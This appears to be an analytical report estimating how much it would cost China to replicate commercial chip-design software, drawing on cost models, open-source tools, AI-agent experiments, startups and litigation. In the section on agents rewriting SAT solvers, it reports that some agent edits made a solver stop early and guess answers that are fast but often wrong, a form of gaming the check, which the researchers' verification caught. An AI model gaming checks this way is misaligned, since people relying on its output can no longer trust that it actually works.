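*R* is the latest year's spending and *g* is the growth rate. Four decades of work cost only about ten times as much as the latest year. For the last five years, the formula gives $5.7 billion. The reported figures for 2021 to 2025 give about $5.6 billion after the same deductions, so the formula works well for recent years. It is less reliable for earlier years. If growth were 8 percent, the total would be $19 billion.

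Because spending has grown so much, older tools are surprisingly cheap to match:

| Quality to match | Share of all past spending | What the vendor spent | Cost if copying takes half the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's tools | 100% | $14.1 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Tools of five years ago | 59% | $8.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Tools of ten years ago | 35% | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion |

The half in the last column is a guess. The vendor's own costs are uncertain too. They aren't adjusted for inflation, and they leave out what other companies spent on tools before Synopsys bought them. Kleinhans counts more than 100 such purchases of companies, business units and technologies. But the costs also include failed products and support for processes that hardly anyone uses now.

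Labour costs also affect the estimate. Reinsch and Junusova report that the industry spends $4.6 billion a year on research and has 43,000 specialists worldwide, while China's firms spend $270 million and have 4,500. That is about $107,000 per specialist worldwide and $60,000 in China, so a given amount of work may cost little more than half as much there.

### What a copier gets for free, and what it doesn't

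Copying is cheaper than inventing partly because the main algorithms are public. Anyone can read how to simplify logic, spread out cells or add up delays along a path. Synopsys keeps its source code secret, but its more than 3,800 patents publicly describe methods, even where they restrict who can use them. The company warns investors that others may independently develop similar technology.

A copier also knows what a good result looks like. Synopsys sold synthesis and place-and-route as separate programs for years before it built Fusion Compiler, which does both on one shared data model. A newcomer can plan for a shared data model from the start. Synopsys's chief executive has said that competitors can't replicate this architecture, which may be true of those with decades of old code.

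Hiring experienced staff may be the biggest saving, because they remember which ideas failed, and papers seldom report failures. Kleinhans lists several Chinese firms with such people. A former corporate vice president of Cadence founded Primarius, and a former president of Synopsys China founded UniVista. X-EPIC, whose founder was a vice president at Synopsys China, hired engineers from Cadence and Synopsys for leading positions.

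None of this supplies the foundry's measurements or customers' bug reports. Cadence's Virtuoso, the standard program for drawing analogue circuits, has more than 450 customers, and its users have been reporting problems for four decades. A copier can't learn from Virtuoso's menus which unusual circuits once made it crash.

Kundojjala and colleagues argue from the history of Mentor, now Siemens EDA, that nobody can rebuild an EDA platform from scratch. Mentor was the largest EDA vendor in the late 1980s when it decided to rewrite its entire software suite. The new version, Release 8.0, ran years late. Mentor lost $61.6 million in one year and cut 15 percent of its staff. When the software came out in 1992, it was slow and full of bugs, and Cadence had already overtaken Mentor.

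Mentor's experience is a good warning about schedules, since the company had the original code and the people who wrote it. But it's one case from more than thirty years ago, and Mentor failed partly because paying customers were waiting for the new version. A state programme with no customers to lose can be late and still succeed. It can also replace one module at a time, which Mentor didn't try.

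### Adding up modules, links and processes

The other method starts from the parts:

*C* = *N* × *m* + *L* × *a* + *P* × *Q*

*N* is the number of modules and *m* is the cost of writing one. *L* is the number of links, meaning pairs of modules whose results must agree, and *a* is the cost of making one pair agree. *P* is the number of manufacturing processes, and *Q* is the cost of qualifying the whole set of modules on one process.

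The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose an engineer costs $150,000 a year.

- Writing a module takes 100 engineers four years, so *m* is $60 million.
- Making a link work takes 20 engineers three years, so *a* is $9 million.
- Qualifying one module on one process takes 10 engineers two years, or $3 million.
- Retuning one link for that process takes 10 engineers one year, or $1.5 million.
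- Test chips cost $45 million per process, a little more than the $40 million that Kundojjala and colleagues give for one set of leading-edge masks.

With 15 modules and 40 links, *Q* is 45 + 60 + 45 = $150 million. A single new module added to a set of trusted tools needs no test chips of its own, because engineers can compare its results with those of the trusted tools.

| Case | Writing ($ million) | Linking | Qualifying | Total |
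|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 module, 4 links, 1 process | 60 | 36 | 9 | 105 |
| 15 modules, 40 links, 1 process | 900 | 360 | 150 | 1,410 |
| 15 modules, 40 links, 4 processes | 900 | 360 | 600 | 1,860 |
| 15 modules, 40 links, 10 processes | 900 | 360 | 1,500 | 2,760 |
| 15 modules, 105 links, 10 processes | 900 | 945 | 2,475 | 4,320 |

Writing the modules makes up 64 percent of the cost when the software supports one process and a third when it supports ten. Qualification costs as much as writing the modules at six processes and makes up more than half of the total at nine or more. Qualification work also never ends, because foundries keep introducing processes.

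The last row shows what happens if every module has to agree with every other one. Fifteen modules have 14 links if they form a chain, but 105 if every pair is linked. A sixteenth module would cost $60 million to write and add up to 15 links, each of which needs retuning for every process. A real flow is somewhere between the two, probably nearer the chain. For instance, a placer has to agree closely with the timing tool but has little to do with the formal verifier.

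The bottom-up estimates for a full set range from $1.4 billion to $4.3 billion, while the top-down method gives $2.5–7.1 billion if a replacement takes half the original work. The ranges overlap, which is mildly reassuring given how rough both methods are. The bottom-up figures are probably too low, because they leave out failed attempts and 15 modules may be too few. Kleinhans counts more than 40 steps in the design process, and if each needed its own module, writing them would cost $2.4 billion.

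The same invented staffing figures give a rough timetable. Writing the modules would take four years, linking them three and qualifying them two, for a total of nine years if the stages run one after another. If linking starts halfway through the writing, the total drops to seven. More money would shorten the writing more than the qualification, which has to wait for test chips. The number of engineers doesn't appear to be the limit, since writing all 15 modules at once would take 1,500, a third of China's 4,500 specialists. Those specialists are, however, scattered over many small firms.

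### Why the target moves

The calculations so far do not account for changes in the vendors' tools. Cadence tells investors that it must adapt its products to the new physics problems that each new process brings. For example, designers had to check five to seven combinations of conditions at 28 nm, but must check 20 to 30 or more at 3 nm. At 7 nm, routing software had to allow for multi-patterning, which prints one layer in several passes. Some 2 nm processes move the power wires to the back of the chip, which changes routing again.

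The established vendors also get a head start. Kundojjala and colleagues say foundries develop PDKs with them 24 months before production begins. If a newcomer first sees the PDK when production starts and then needs two years to qualify its tools, it will finish when the process is two years old and the established vendors are working on the next one.

How fast a newcomer catches up depends on its speed relative to theirs:

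*T* = *G* / (*s* − 1)

*G* is how many years behind the newcomer is, and *s* is how many years' worth of the vendors' progress it makes in one year. A newcomer that is eight years behind and moves twice as fast as the vendors needs eight years to catch up. At one and a half times their speed it needs sixteen, and at equal speed it never catches up.

If the target stands still, the time is only *G* / *s*, so the same newcomer, at twice the vendors' speed, needs four years instead of eight. This matters because export controls on chipmaking machines are meant to keep Chinese foundries at older processes. The more those controls succeed, the longer a Chinese tool maker can work on the same process. It won't learn to support 2 nm that way, but designers who use Chinese foundries don't need 2 nm support if none of those foundries can make 2 nm chips.

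### How much worse a tool can be

Designers can usually still produce a chip with a worse tool, but the chip may be slower or larger, use more power, or take several more months to design. Sign-off tools are a partial exception, though designers can compensate for a weaker one with wider safety margins. The estimate therefore depends on how much worse a chip, or how long a delay, a buyer will accept.

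A company that buys 10,000 wafers a year (the discs on which factories make chips) at $30,000 each, the price Reinsch and Junusova give for 2 nm, spends $300 million on them. If worse placement software made its chip 10 percent larger, the company would need about 10 percent more wafers, which would cost another $30 million a year. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that chip designers without factories spend $80,000–150,000 per engineer each year on tools, IP and verification, or $24–45 million for a team of 300. Even if all of that became free, the extra wafers would cost at least two-thirds of what the company saved.

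Delay can cost a company more than a larger chip would. In an example from Kundojjala and colleagues, finishing a $200 million product six months sooner is worth over $100 million. That seems high, because it implies that half the product's value falls in those six months, but delay could certainly be the bigger loss for a company racing a rival.

For a small firm that buys 500 wafers a year at the same price, by contrast, a 10 percent larger chip adds $1.5 million a year in wafer costs. That is less than the $2.4–4.5 million that a team of 30 would spend on tools, IP and verification, so a much cheaper tool could be worth having even if it is clearly worse. On an older process, where wafers cost less, the firm could accept an even larger increase in chip size.

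A state cut off from the best design tools has to choose between a worse chip and no chip, so it should accept much worse chips than a company that can still buy those tools. If its AI chips run 20 percent slower, it needs 25 percent more of them for the same work. If they are also 10 percent larger, it needs about 38 percent more wafers. A state with idle factories can make the extra wafers, but one already short of capacity can't easily do so. Controls on chipmaking machines therefore also make poor design software more expensive to use.

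Accepting lower quality also makes the copy much cheaper. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, Synopsys said in early 2016 that every 10 nm and 7 nm design sent to a factory by then had used its tools. Many of these were probably test chips, and the tools surely needed more tuning before they suited mass production. Still, tools from ten years ago could already handle 7 nm in some form. Reinsch and Junusova describe how SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes 7 nm chips with older lithography machines. A state that wants to design for that process and would accept tools of 2016 quality should therefore use the $2.5 billion row of the first table instead of the $7.1 billion one.

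### What the published forecasts assumed

Most published forecasts give longer times than that, but they are answers to a harder question. Besides the two think-tank reports, the sources include an interview in *Synopsys, Cadence Design Systems* (2025) from In Practise, a site that sells interviews with industry insiders to investors.

| Forecast | Date | Claim | Earliest year implied | Main assumption |
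|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinhans | December 2022 | No viable Chinese rival for the whole flow this decade | 2030 | Controls hold Chinese foundries above 14 nm |
| In Practise | June 2025 | An end-to-end set could take 10 to 15 years | 2035–2040 | Engineers with the right skills stay scarce |
| Reinsch and Junusova | October 2025 | Leading Chinese tools unlikely for at least another decade | 2035 | China manages single steps but not the whole flow |

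Kleinhans wrote two months after the United States restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China. He reasoned that Chinese makers of design tools would need data from TSMC or Samsung for anything below 14 nm, and that Washington could easily block their access to it. But he also mentions reports that SMIC could make 7 nm chips, which would give Chinese tool makers a domestic source of data. His argument still holds for 3 nm but is much weaker for 7 nm. His paper, which the State Department's intelligence bureau supported, recommends using EDA as a chokepoint, and that advice looks better if China would recover slowly. Empyrean, the Chinese vendor with the most reason to predict a fast recovery, wasn't much more optimistic. It hoped to offer a full flow for cutting-edge logic chips by 2030.

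Reinsch and Junusova's forecast comes from unnamed experts. Their next sentence, on alternatives for single steps, closely follows what Kleinhans wrote in 2022, so the two forecasts may not be independent. If the ten-year figure also came from him, they are counting it from a date three years later than he did. Reinsch and Junusova list the equipment makers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation and the software vendors' association among their funders. Companies that sell to China have a reason to warn that controls will quickly create Chinese rivals. A forecast of ten years or more doesn't support that warning, which makes the forecast slightly more believable.

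An anonymous interviewee in In Practise, asked about the technology alone and not the vendors' hold on their customers, called an end-to-end solution "nearly impossible". The interviewee's reasons were that few people understand both software and chip design, and that most EDA engineers are moving into AI. Those reasons apply to a company hiring on the open market, but a state can train people for years and pay them whatever it takes to stay. Because the interviewee is anonymous, readers also can't check for a conflict of interest.

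None of the three specifies how good the replacement must be, beyond words like "leading" and "viable", and all three predate the AI agents of 2026, which could speed up the writing of modules in particular. The mid-2030s seems a reasonable guess for tools that match the American ones at the newest processes, though that depends on access to a foundry's data. The illustrative timetable gives seven to nine years to build a usable set of tools for 7 nm from nothing, but Empyrean has existed since 2009 and many of its Chinese rivals since about 2020, so a state that tolerates worse chips might have such a set by around 2030 or sooner.

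## What open-source tools and AI agents show about the cost of copying

On small budgets, university groups have written open-source programs for most steps from RTL code to layout. These tools are weak but usable, and engineers have sent chips designed with them to factories. More recently, AI agents have improved one such program for a few thousand dollars. These projects give some idea of how far estimates of the cost of copying, now in the billions of dollars, could fall.

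### What the open tools cover

Yosys does logic synthesis. It reads RTL code and passes the logic to another open program, ABC, which simplifies it and picks the cells. OpenROAD turns the resulting netlist into a layout. It began in 2018 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and its original goal was to turn RTL code into a layout within 24 hours without human help. Guthaus, Batten and colleagues say in *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) that DARPA has paid for an entirely open toolchain. China's iEDA covers roughly the same steps as OpenROAD.

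| Toolkit | Steps it covers | What designers add | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys with ABC | Logic synthesis | OpenROAD or iEDA for the layout | The chips in the next two rows |
| OpenROAD | Placement, clock tree, routing | Open programs for extraction, rule checks and layout versus schematic | Basilisk (below) and many small designs at 130 nm |
| iEDA | Placement, clock tree, routing, timing and power analysis | Yosys for synthesis, commercial tools for sign-off | One working chip at 110 nm by early 2023, and two more at the factory, at 110 nm and 28 nm |

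Li and colleagues report that their three chips have 700,000 to 1.5 million gates. When they wrote, iEDA had no design-rule checker or layout-versus-schematic check, though they planned to add both.

The iEDA paper doesn't give a budget, but it lists 56 authors. If all of them had worked on iEDA full time at China's average of about $60,000 per specialist, the project would have cost $3.4 million a year, about one four-hundredth of what Synopsys probably spends on developing chip design software. The true cost could be lower, since many of the authors were at universities and presumably had other work.

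Most designs made with Yosys and OpenROAD are much smaller than iEDA's chips. Google paid for manufacturing runs at SkyWater that were open to anyone who published their whole design, and a lottery picked 40 projects for each run. According to Sauter and colleagues, such chips usually have fewer than 150,000 gates and leave most of their area empty, so they are a weak test of the tools on hard designs.

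### Basilisk, a larger test

In 2024, Sauter and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna designed a chip called Basilisk to find the tools' limits. It has a 64-bit processor that can run Linux, plus circuits for USB and a display. Its logic is equivalent to 1.1 million simple gates, or about 4.4 million transistors. That is large for an open-source chip, but AMD's MI455X has about 70,000 times as many transistors. IHP, a German research institute that publishes the PDK for its 130 nm process, manufactured the chip.

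The team started from an earlier open flow for a similar chip and made three changes to synthesis, each on top of the last:

| Synthesis flow | Logic area (million gates) | Clock | Gates on the longest path | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.8 | 33 MHz | 182 | 5.4 hours |
| Simpler selection circuits | 1.4 | 37 MHz | 149 | 2.8 hours |
| New optimisation script, correct gate delays | 1.1 | 71 MHz | 54 | 2.2 hours |
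| Better arithmetic circuits | 1.1 | 77 MHz | 51 | 2.2 hours |

The first change fixed how Yosys handles code that picks one nine-bit entry from a list. The circuit only needs to shift in steps of nine bits, but Yosys built one that could shift by any number of bits, which took far more gates. The second change included fixing the settings that had made ABC ignore all gate delays. The third targeted the slowest part of the chip, a multiplier followed by two additions. Yosys used the same adder design everywhere, regardless of how quickly a signal was needed, so the researchers built a faster version by hand.

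The layout also needed work, because the old flow left hundreds of design-rule violations after routing. The team used fewer and larger memory blocks, changed OpenROAD's settings to spread out crowded cells, and moved more wires onto the upper metal layers. The router then finished with no violations. The process was far from DARPA's goal of layout without human help, and the researchers say they deliberately kept people involved so that they could understand each step.

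The researchers calculated the 77 MHz figure for typical conditions rather than measuring it on a finished chip. Although they used the best open flow of 2024, they loaded its Yosys netlist into a commercial synthesis tool to get accurate timing.

They also compared their results with those of a commercial synthesis flow for the same chip. Their best results for logic area and longest path were both within 50 percent of the commercial ones. A path 50 percent longer makes the clock a third slower. A chip with both penalties in full would need 2.25 times as much logic area to do the same work in the same time.

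Much of this gap comes from weak links between the tools. Yosys ignores timing and placement when it restructures logic, so it can produce a netlist that is hard or impossible to route. OpenROAD can't send the netlist back for restructuring and can only resize cells and add or remove buffers. Commercial tools plan for the layout during synthesis and have larger libraries of ready-made circuits. The open projects have separate developers, and Sauter and colleagues think closer integration would take long-term planning between the projects. Unlike volunteers and universities, a state programme could order that planning.

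Still, a handful of researchers more than doubled the chip's speed with a few repairs and published techniques. They had a lot of help from the developers of Yosys and ABC, who could run the same design on the same public process files.

A year later, Krupp, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Improving Chip Design Enablement for Universities in Europe* that open flows couldn't yet compete with commercial ones on speed, power and area. One of them, Luca Benini, also worked on Basilisk, so this is partly the same group's opinion, but they have every reason to like open tools and are unlikely to be biased against them. The newest results, from 2026, come from AI agents working on ABC.

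### Why foundries publish so few kits

Anyone trying open tools on a newer process needs its process design kit (PDK). Krupp and colleagues say the open PDKs that can be used to make real chips cover only old processes, such as 180 nm and 130 nm, and exist because a foundry published them out of goodwill. Guthaus and colleagues mention plans for one at 90 nm. For the newest nodes, the only open kits are academic ones such as ASAP7.

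A PDK reveals a good deal about how a foundry makes its chips, so foundries worry about leaks. They also don't want to spend time on people who may never order anything. Guthaus and colleagues describe the conditions that result:

- Many foundries want a commitment to manufacture a chip before they hand over the full kit, although designers need the kit to decide whether the chip is worth making.
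- Some impose a one-year wait on users who want to switch to a competitor's similar process.
- Export rules can depend on a student's nationality, visa or even current location. Some courses have had to run two flows, one with the real kit and one with an academic kit.

Krupp and colleagues add that universities must have completed chips on several earlier generations before they can get a kit for a recent one, and that some kits must stay on isolated computers in a secure room. A kit for 28 nm or below can also exceed a terabyte, take specialists days to install and need several updates a year.

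Most academics can't afford these processes anyway. Krupp and colleagues estimate that a production-ready design costs $5 million at 130 nm and $725 million at 2 nm. A tiny test chip on a shared wafer costs much less, close to $100,000 for four square millimetres at 16 nm, but that is still a lot for a research group that may need several attempts.

Secrecy about a manufacturing process hurts open-source developers more than it hurts a company. Basilisk improved because outsiders could reproduce its problems. On a secret process, every helper would have to sign the foundry's confidentiality agreement, and nobody could publish the rule files or library data needed to reproduce a bug. Developers can practise on ASAP7 instead, but no factory makes chips with it, so they can't check whether their extractor correctly predicts a real chip's delays.

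At 130 nm, where an open kit exists, the software is clearly the main constraint on designers, as the gap of up to 50 percent shows. At newer nodes, they can't start without a kit. iEDA suggests that open algorithms can go further when someone supplies the data, because its developers got a 28 nm layout to the factory. It is unclear whether the algorithms would work at 7 nm, where the rules are much harder. The Chinese government, unlike a university, can press a Chinese foundry to share a kit with a Chinese tool maker.

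### Agents that rewrite design software

The evidence on AI agents is strongest for programs whose answers a computer can check. One such program is the SAT solver, which formal verification software uses to find values that make a logical formula true or to prove that none exist. Researchers hold a yearly competition to find the fastest solver.

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system from Nvidia that rewrites whole solvers. It started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each round, one language model planned a change and another edited the code. The system then compiled the new version and checked its answers. If the answer was that a formula could be true, the checker tried the proposed values. If the answer was that it could not, a separate program checked the solver's proof. Versions that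 passed ran on the 400 problems from 2024, which took about an hour on 800 processors.

After 70 rounds, the researchers tested the best versions on the 2025 competition's problems, which the system had never used. The three best solved 347, 345 and 344 problems. The top two human-designed entries solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The 4 percent gain over the winner is notable because experts have been tuning these solvers for decades.

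The checks mattered a lot. During the main run, 24 versions crashed, gave answers that failed the checks, or became much slower. In an early trial of 20 rounds without the researchers' written rules, seven versions failed and eight got much worse. Some of the agents' changes made the solver stop early and guess that a formula could be true, which is fast but often wrong.

This kind of work isn't limited to American companies. In *SolSearch*, Sheng and Huang (2025) of East China Normal University in Shanghai used a language model to improve Z3, a widely used solver. Z3's score improved by 11 percent on a measure that averages running time and penalises unsolved problems. They call the results preliminary.

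ABC is a harder and more relevant target because it is part of the actual design flow. Yu and Ren (2026), in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, worked on a version with 1.2 million lines of code in more than 4,000 files. They assigned one agent to the order of the optimisation steps, one to simplifying the logic and one to choosing cells. A fourth agent planned the work, and all four used Claude Sonnet 4.5. After every change, a formal check had to show that the circuits still did the same thing. The new version then processed a set of test circuits in eight ways, using ASAP7. The system kept changes that improved the results.

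Their score multiplies area by delay, so lower is better:

| Version of ABC | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard ABC | 1.21 |
| ABC with existing research code added (the baseline) | 1.00 |
| Baseline with a new step order only | 0.962 |
| Baseline with new logic simplification only | 0.957 |
| Baseline with new cell selection only | 0.988 |
| Baseline with all three | 0.917 |

The agents improved on the baseline by 8.3 percent. The improvement from standard ABC to the baseline was more than twice as large, and it came from published methods. An agent also helped with that earlier step by surveying the research code and recommending what to include. This may be the more useful skill for someone copying chip design software, since decades of EDA papers contain ideas that were never built into a finished tool.

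The model usage cost about $2,400, roughly four days' pay for an engineer on $150,000 a year. More than half of that paid for the agents to read ABC before they changed anything, and each later round cost $60–80. The total excludes the 87 computers that ran the tests and the time of the two researchers, who wrote a tutorial on ABC for the agents.

The measurements stop before placement and routing, so some of the gain could disappear once the wires are added. Even if the full 8.3 percent carried over to Basilisk, it wouldn't close a gap of up to 50 percent. The agents were good at adjusting and combining methods that ABC already had, but their attempts at entirely new algorithms tended to crash or produce wrong circuits. Yu and Ren say agents perform well only with enough expert guidance. But that was true of a model now more than a year old, and newer ones are much stronger, so the result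 is better read as a minimum.

### Why OpenAI licensed the tools

If AI could cheaply replace commercial design software, an AI company would have little reason to pay for it. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to build a model called GPT-Synopsys. *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI gets a licence for Synopsys's tools and that the two companies share the revenue. An engineer sets a design goal, and agents then run the tools, interpret the results and make changes until they have a checked result for the engineer to review.

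The model will therefore operate the existing software rather than replace it. This is weak evidence that the trusted tools are still hard to copy, because OpenAI may have just wanted to reach Synopsys's customers quickly, and a licence is faster than developing new tools even when development is affordable. The agreement could also make Synopsys harder to displace, because a rival would need both good tools and an AI model that can use them.

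IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), which summarises a Nikkei Asia report, quotes Synopsys's chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, as saying the company was exploring similar partnerships with Chinese AI labs to make such tools for the Chinese market. If that happens, Chinese engineers would design chips faster, but on software that Washington can still cut off. They might also have less reason to try Chinese tools, so a ban on the partnerships could help Chinese vendors.

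### Which costs AI lowers

In the cost formula for a replacement, AI mainly reduces the cost of writing modules and making them agree. With the invented figures used earlier, a full set of 15 modules and 40 links costs $1.41 billion for one manufacturing process and $2.76 billion for ten. If agents cut the writing cost by 80 percent and the linking cost by half, but didn't change the cost of qualification, both totals would fall by $900 million. That is 64 percent of the cost for one process but only 33 percent for ten.

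Agents will also speed up qualification somewhat, because much of it is engineers' work. They can compare a new tool with a trusted one and fix the code where the results differ. But they can't work out a foundry's metal thicknesses or transistor behaviour without measurements, or make a test chip come back sooner. If agents cut the four years of writing software to one, the nine-year timetable would shrink to six, and most of the remaining time would be spent on links and qualification.

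How much users need to trust a vendor also depends on the type of tool. A formal check can prove that a netlist matches the RTL code, no matter which person or AI agent wrote the synthesis tool, so the designer needs less trust in the vendor. No such proof exists for an extractor or a design-rule checker, because the right answer depends on what happens in the factory. Customers, and the foundry that has to accept the tool for sign-off, will want to see working chips first.

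AI lowers the cost of writing code for the established vendors too, but a newcomer can still catch up sooner if both speed up equally. A newcomer that is eight years behind and moves twice as fast as the vendors needs eight years to catch up. If AI doubles the speed of both, it needs only four, because the old work it has to repeat takes half as long. But if AI doubles only the vendors' speed, the two move equally fast and the newcomer never catches up. Whether and how soon Chinese tool makers catch up therefore depends heavily on whether they have AI models about as good as the vendors' and a foundry that lets them test the results.

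## Why startups sell single tools while a state can rebuild the whole set

By the earlier estimates, copying a full set of design tools would cost a few billion dollars, which some investors could afford. Yet new companies in this industry usually sell one tool, or tools for one type of chip. Cost is part of the reason, but foundries and customers also have good reasons to avoid a newcomer. A government can change some of those reasons in ways an investor can't.

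### What a startup runs into

With the invented figures used earlier, one module with four links on one manufacturing process costs $105 million, and a full set costs $1.41 billion. ChipAgents, a startup that builds AI agents to design and check chips, has raised about $134 million in total (Stanciuc, *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*, 2026). Agentrys, a similar startup, raised $24.5 million from MediaTek and others (Hess, *Agentrys, agentic chip design startup backed by MediaTek, raises US$24.5M in funding*, 2026). A well-funded startup can therefore pay for about one module.

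Once the tool is on sale, the market leader can outspend the newcomer. Wally Rhines, who ran Mentor from 1993 to 2017, wrote on the industry site SemiWiki that the leading supplier has an average share of 67 percent in the forty largest product categories. Larger companies hold the larger categories. Suppose a category is worth $300 million a year and every supplier spends 35 percent of revenue on research, which Kleinhans gives as the low end for the industry. A leader with 67 percent of the market would have about $70 million a year to improve its tool, while a newcomer with 5 percent would have about $5 million.

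The newcomer also needs a foundry to qualify its tool. Foundries can't qualify every tool, according to the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, which questioned customers and rivals in 2024 when Synopsys was buying Ansys. Each additional supplier also means more work for a foundry. Customers are more likely to trust qualified tools, and one told the CMA that it preferred to design only with those.

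Customers have the most to lose from an unproven tool. Suppose a customer designs one advanced chip a year, and a startup's timing analyser would save it $2 million on each. If a failed attempt costs $75 million, raising the chance of failure by 2.7 percentage points would cancel the saving. To show with 95 percent confidence that its tool adds less risk than that, the startup would need about 110 successful chips in a row, which it can't get unless customers use the tool before it is proven. A customer can reduce the risk by running the old tool alongside the new one, but then it pays for both.

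Kundojjala and colleagues report that vendors' sales practices also hold startups back. The largest customers sign multi-year contracts for a vendor's whole range, with secondary tools included free, so they have little reason to look at a rival's version. When a customer does announce a test of another tool, the current vendor typically offers 15–25 percent off, and the customer accepts without finishing the test, leaving the startup with no sale after a lot of work.

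Nearly all the customers who answered the CMA's questions, however, rated a tool's quality as very important, and they cared less about whether the vendor sold a full range. Larger customers said they mixed the best tools from several vendors. Both accounts could be right if big customers mix tools but choose mainly among suppliers they already trust. Kundojjala and colleagues put yearly customer retention at over 95 percent for core tools and over 99 percent for sign-off and analogue tools, which suggests that few customers switch.

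### Magma and ATopTech

Magma Design Automation got further than most startups. It began in 1997 with software for physical layout, went public in 2001, and added other tools until it competed with all three big vendors. Revenue peaked at $214 million in fiscal 2008, which made Magma the fourth-largest company in the industry. An analyst told SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, that Magma had the right place-and-route product at the right time, until Cadence and Synopsys broadened their own ranges.

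Synopsys sued Magma in 2004 over two patents. Magma agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle, and the companies licensed patents to each other (Stefanini, *Synopsys, Magma Make Peace*, 2007). By fiscal 2011 Magma's revenue had fallen to $139 million, and in February 2012 Synopsys bought the company for $523 million (McGrath, *Magma's Madhavan won't join Synopsys*, 2012). The settlement cost only about 6 percent of one good year's revenue, so it can't alone explain Magma's decline, but years in court must also have taken up money and managers' time.

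The lawsuit against ATopTech did much more damage. ATopTech sold a place-and-route program called Aprisa. In 2013 Synopsys sued the company for copying parts of the command set of its timing analyser, PrimeTime. Engineers run such tools with long scripts of commands, so a new tool that accepts familiar commands is much easier to adopt. The court ruled that copyright protected the copied parts, and in March 2016 a jury awarded Synopsys $30.4 million (Synopsys, 2016).

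ATopTech (2016) replied that the jury had cleared it over the other copyrighted product in the case and had rejected Synopsys's contract claims. It also said the trial had proved that PrimeTime lost no sales. But in December the court issued an injunction that, according to Synopsys (2016), barred ATopTech from selling any product with PrimeTime's report formats or certain of its commands, and from supporting such products after March 2017. The ban did not cover commands in SDC, the common format for timing targets. A newcomer can therefore support the open formats fairly safely, but copying a vendor's own commands is risky, and customers' scripts are full of them.

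ATopTech filed for bankruptcy in January 2017, after losing the case (ABI, *Software Company Files for Bankruptcy*). It had chosen the venture capital firm Draper Athena as its buyer, but the sale needed approval from the US committee that reviews foreign investment (National Law Review, *Upcoming/New CFIUS Filing*, 2017). By April the original sale plan had collapsed (Montgomery, *ATopTech Scrambling To Rework Disrupted Ch. 11 Sale Plan*, 2017).

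ATopTech's technology survived under a new company, Avatar, which acquired it in 2017. Leading foundries qualified Avatar's tools for processes including 28 nm and 7 nm. Siemens (2020) then agreed to buy Avatar and add its Aprisa software to the Siemens range. According to PatSnap's *Synopsys v. Avatar Integrated & Siemens*, Synopsys had sued Avatar over three patents a month earlier, and the case ended in 2024 with each side paying its own costs. Kleinhans also traces a Chinese firm, Giga-DA, to the collapse of ATopTech and Avatar. If that is right, a lawsuit between two Californian companies may have helped a Chinese competitor get started.

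Some lawsuits are less destructive. In 2024 a jury awarded Synopsys $546,000 against Real Intent, a smaller rival, according to Exlitem's *Jury Rules in Copyright Infringement Lawsuit* (2024).

### Why being bought is the usual plan

Startups are bought far more often than they are sued. Synopsys has made a hundred or more purchases in its history, and it bought seven EDA businesses in the two years before the CMA's decision. Rhines writes that most gains in market share come from acquisitions. Even Synopsys told the CMA that it lacked the ability and incentive to develop one kind of sign-off software itself. That statement deserves some caution because Synopsys was asking for permission to buy Ansys at the time.

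A startup founder who hopes to sell the company should put every engineer on one tool, because a vendor that already has fourteen good modules will pay for a better fifteenth but not for second-rate copies of the other fourteen. Merger regulators do little to change this incentive. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission required Synopsys and Ansys to sell several lines of business as a condition of their merger, as Ferguson explains in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). But the three concerns that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had about the merger all involved products that both companies already sold. A startup whose tool fills a gap in the buyer's range should therefore raise fewer objections.

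People disagree about whether this system rewards new ideas. Bahar, Jones and colleagues say in *Workshops on Extreme Scale Design Automation (ESDA) Challenges and Opportunities* (2020) that startups no longer thrive in EDA, and that the big three often starve the few useful ones and then absorb them. Magma's $523 million sale looks like a decent reward by comparison, and investors are clearly willing to fund new firms again.

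Startups have also overturned the industry before. Rhines describes how Computervision, Calma and Applicon led in the 1970s and gave way to Daisy, Mentor and Valid in the 1980s, and how Cadence and Synopsys later joined Mentor as leaders. The newcomers won with new kinds of tools, such as Synopsys's logic synthesis, and didn't have to copy everything the old leaders sold.

AI agents could be the next such opening, but for now many of the new companies build on the old tools. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) describes one group of startups whose agents plug into a customer's existing design flow and learn from its engineers. Another group, which includes Ricursive (valued at $4 billion), designs whole chips, but chip companies may see these firms as competitors and refuse to share data with them. A country that loses access to Synopsys's tools also loses much of what the first group's agents run on.

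### What a state can do differently

Private investors would struggle to justify funding the full set of tools. If they spread the $1.41 billion over eight years and want a return of 20 percent a year, the company has to be worth about $2.9 billion at the end, even if success is certain. If only one such project in five succeeds, the successful one has to be worth $14.5 billion.

Synopsys paid about 3.75 times yearly revenue for Magma and, Kundojjala and colleagues estimate, 12 times for Ansys. To justify the investment, the successful company would need yearly revenue of $3.9 billion at the Magma multiple or $1.2 billion at the Ansys multiple. Kleinhans estimates that China's entire EDA market was worth $1.4–1.9 billion in 2021. So the investment makes sense only if the company takes most of that market or sells widely abroad, and if buyers pay a high multiple of its revenue.

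A government can ignore this calculation because it wants the chips the tools make possible and doesn't need to sell the company. But it has to spend enough. Stewart Randall, a consultant, wrote on the news site TechNode that in 2019 Chinese EDA firms could reclaim 30 percent of their development costs, up to about $4.3 million. That is only 4 percent of the $105 million for one module. Direct grants were larger, and one group received 400 million yuan, about $57 million, from the central and Shenzhen governments. Public money also goes into new firms alongside private money. In November 2026 a Shanghai future-industries fund led an investment of nearly 100 million yuan in an AI chip-design startup, according to 新浪网's *成立6个月融资数亿，清华团队用AI颠覆芯片设计* (2026).

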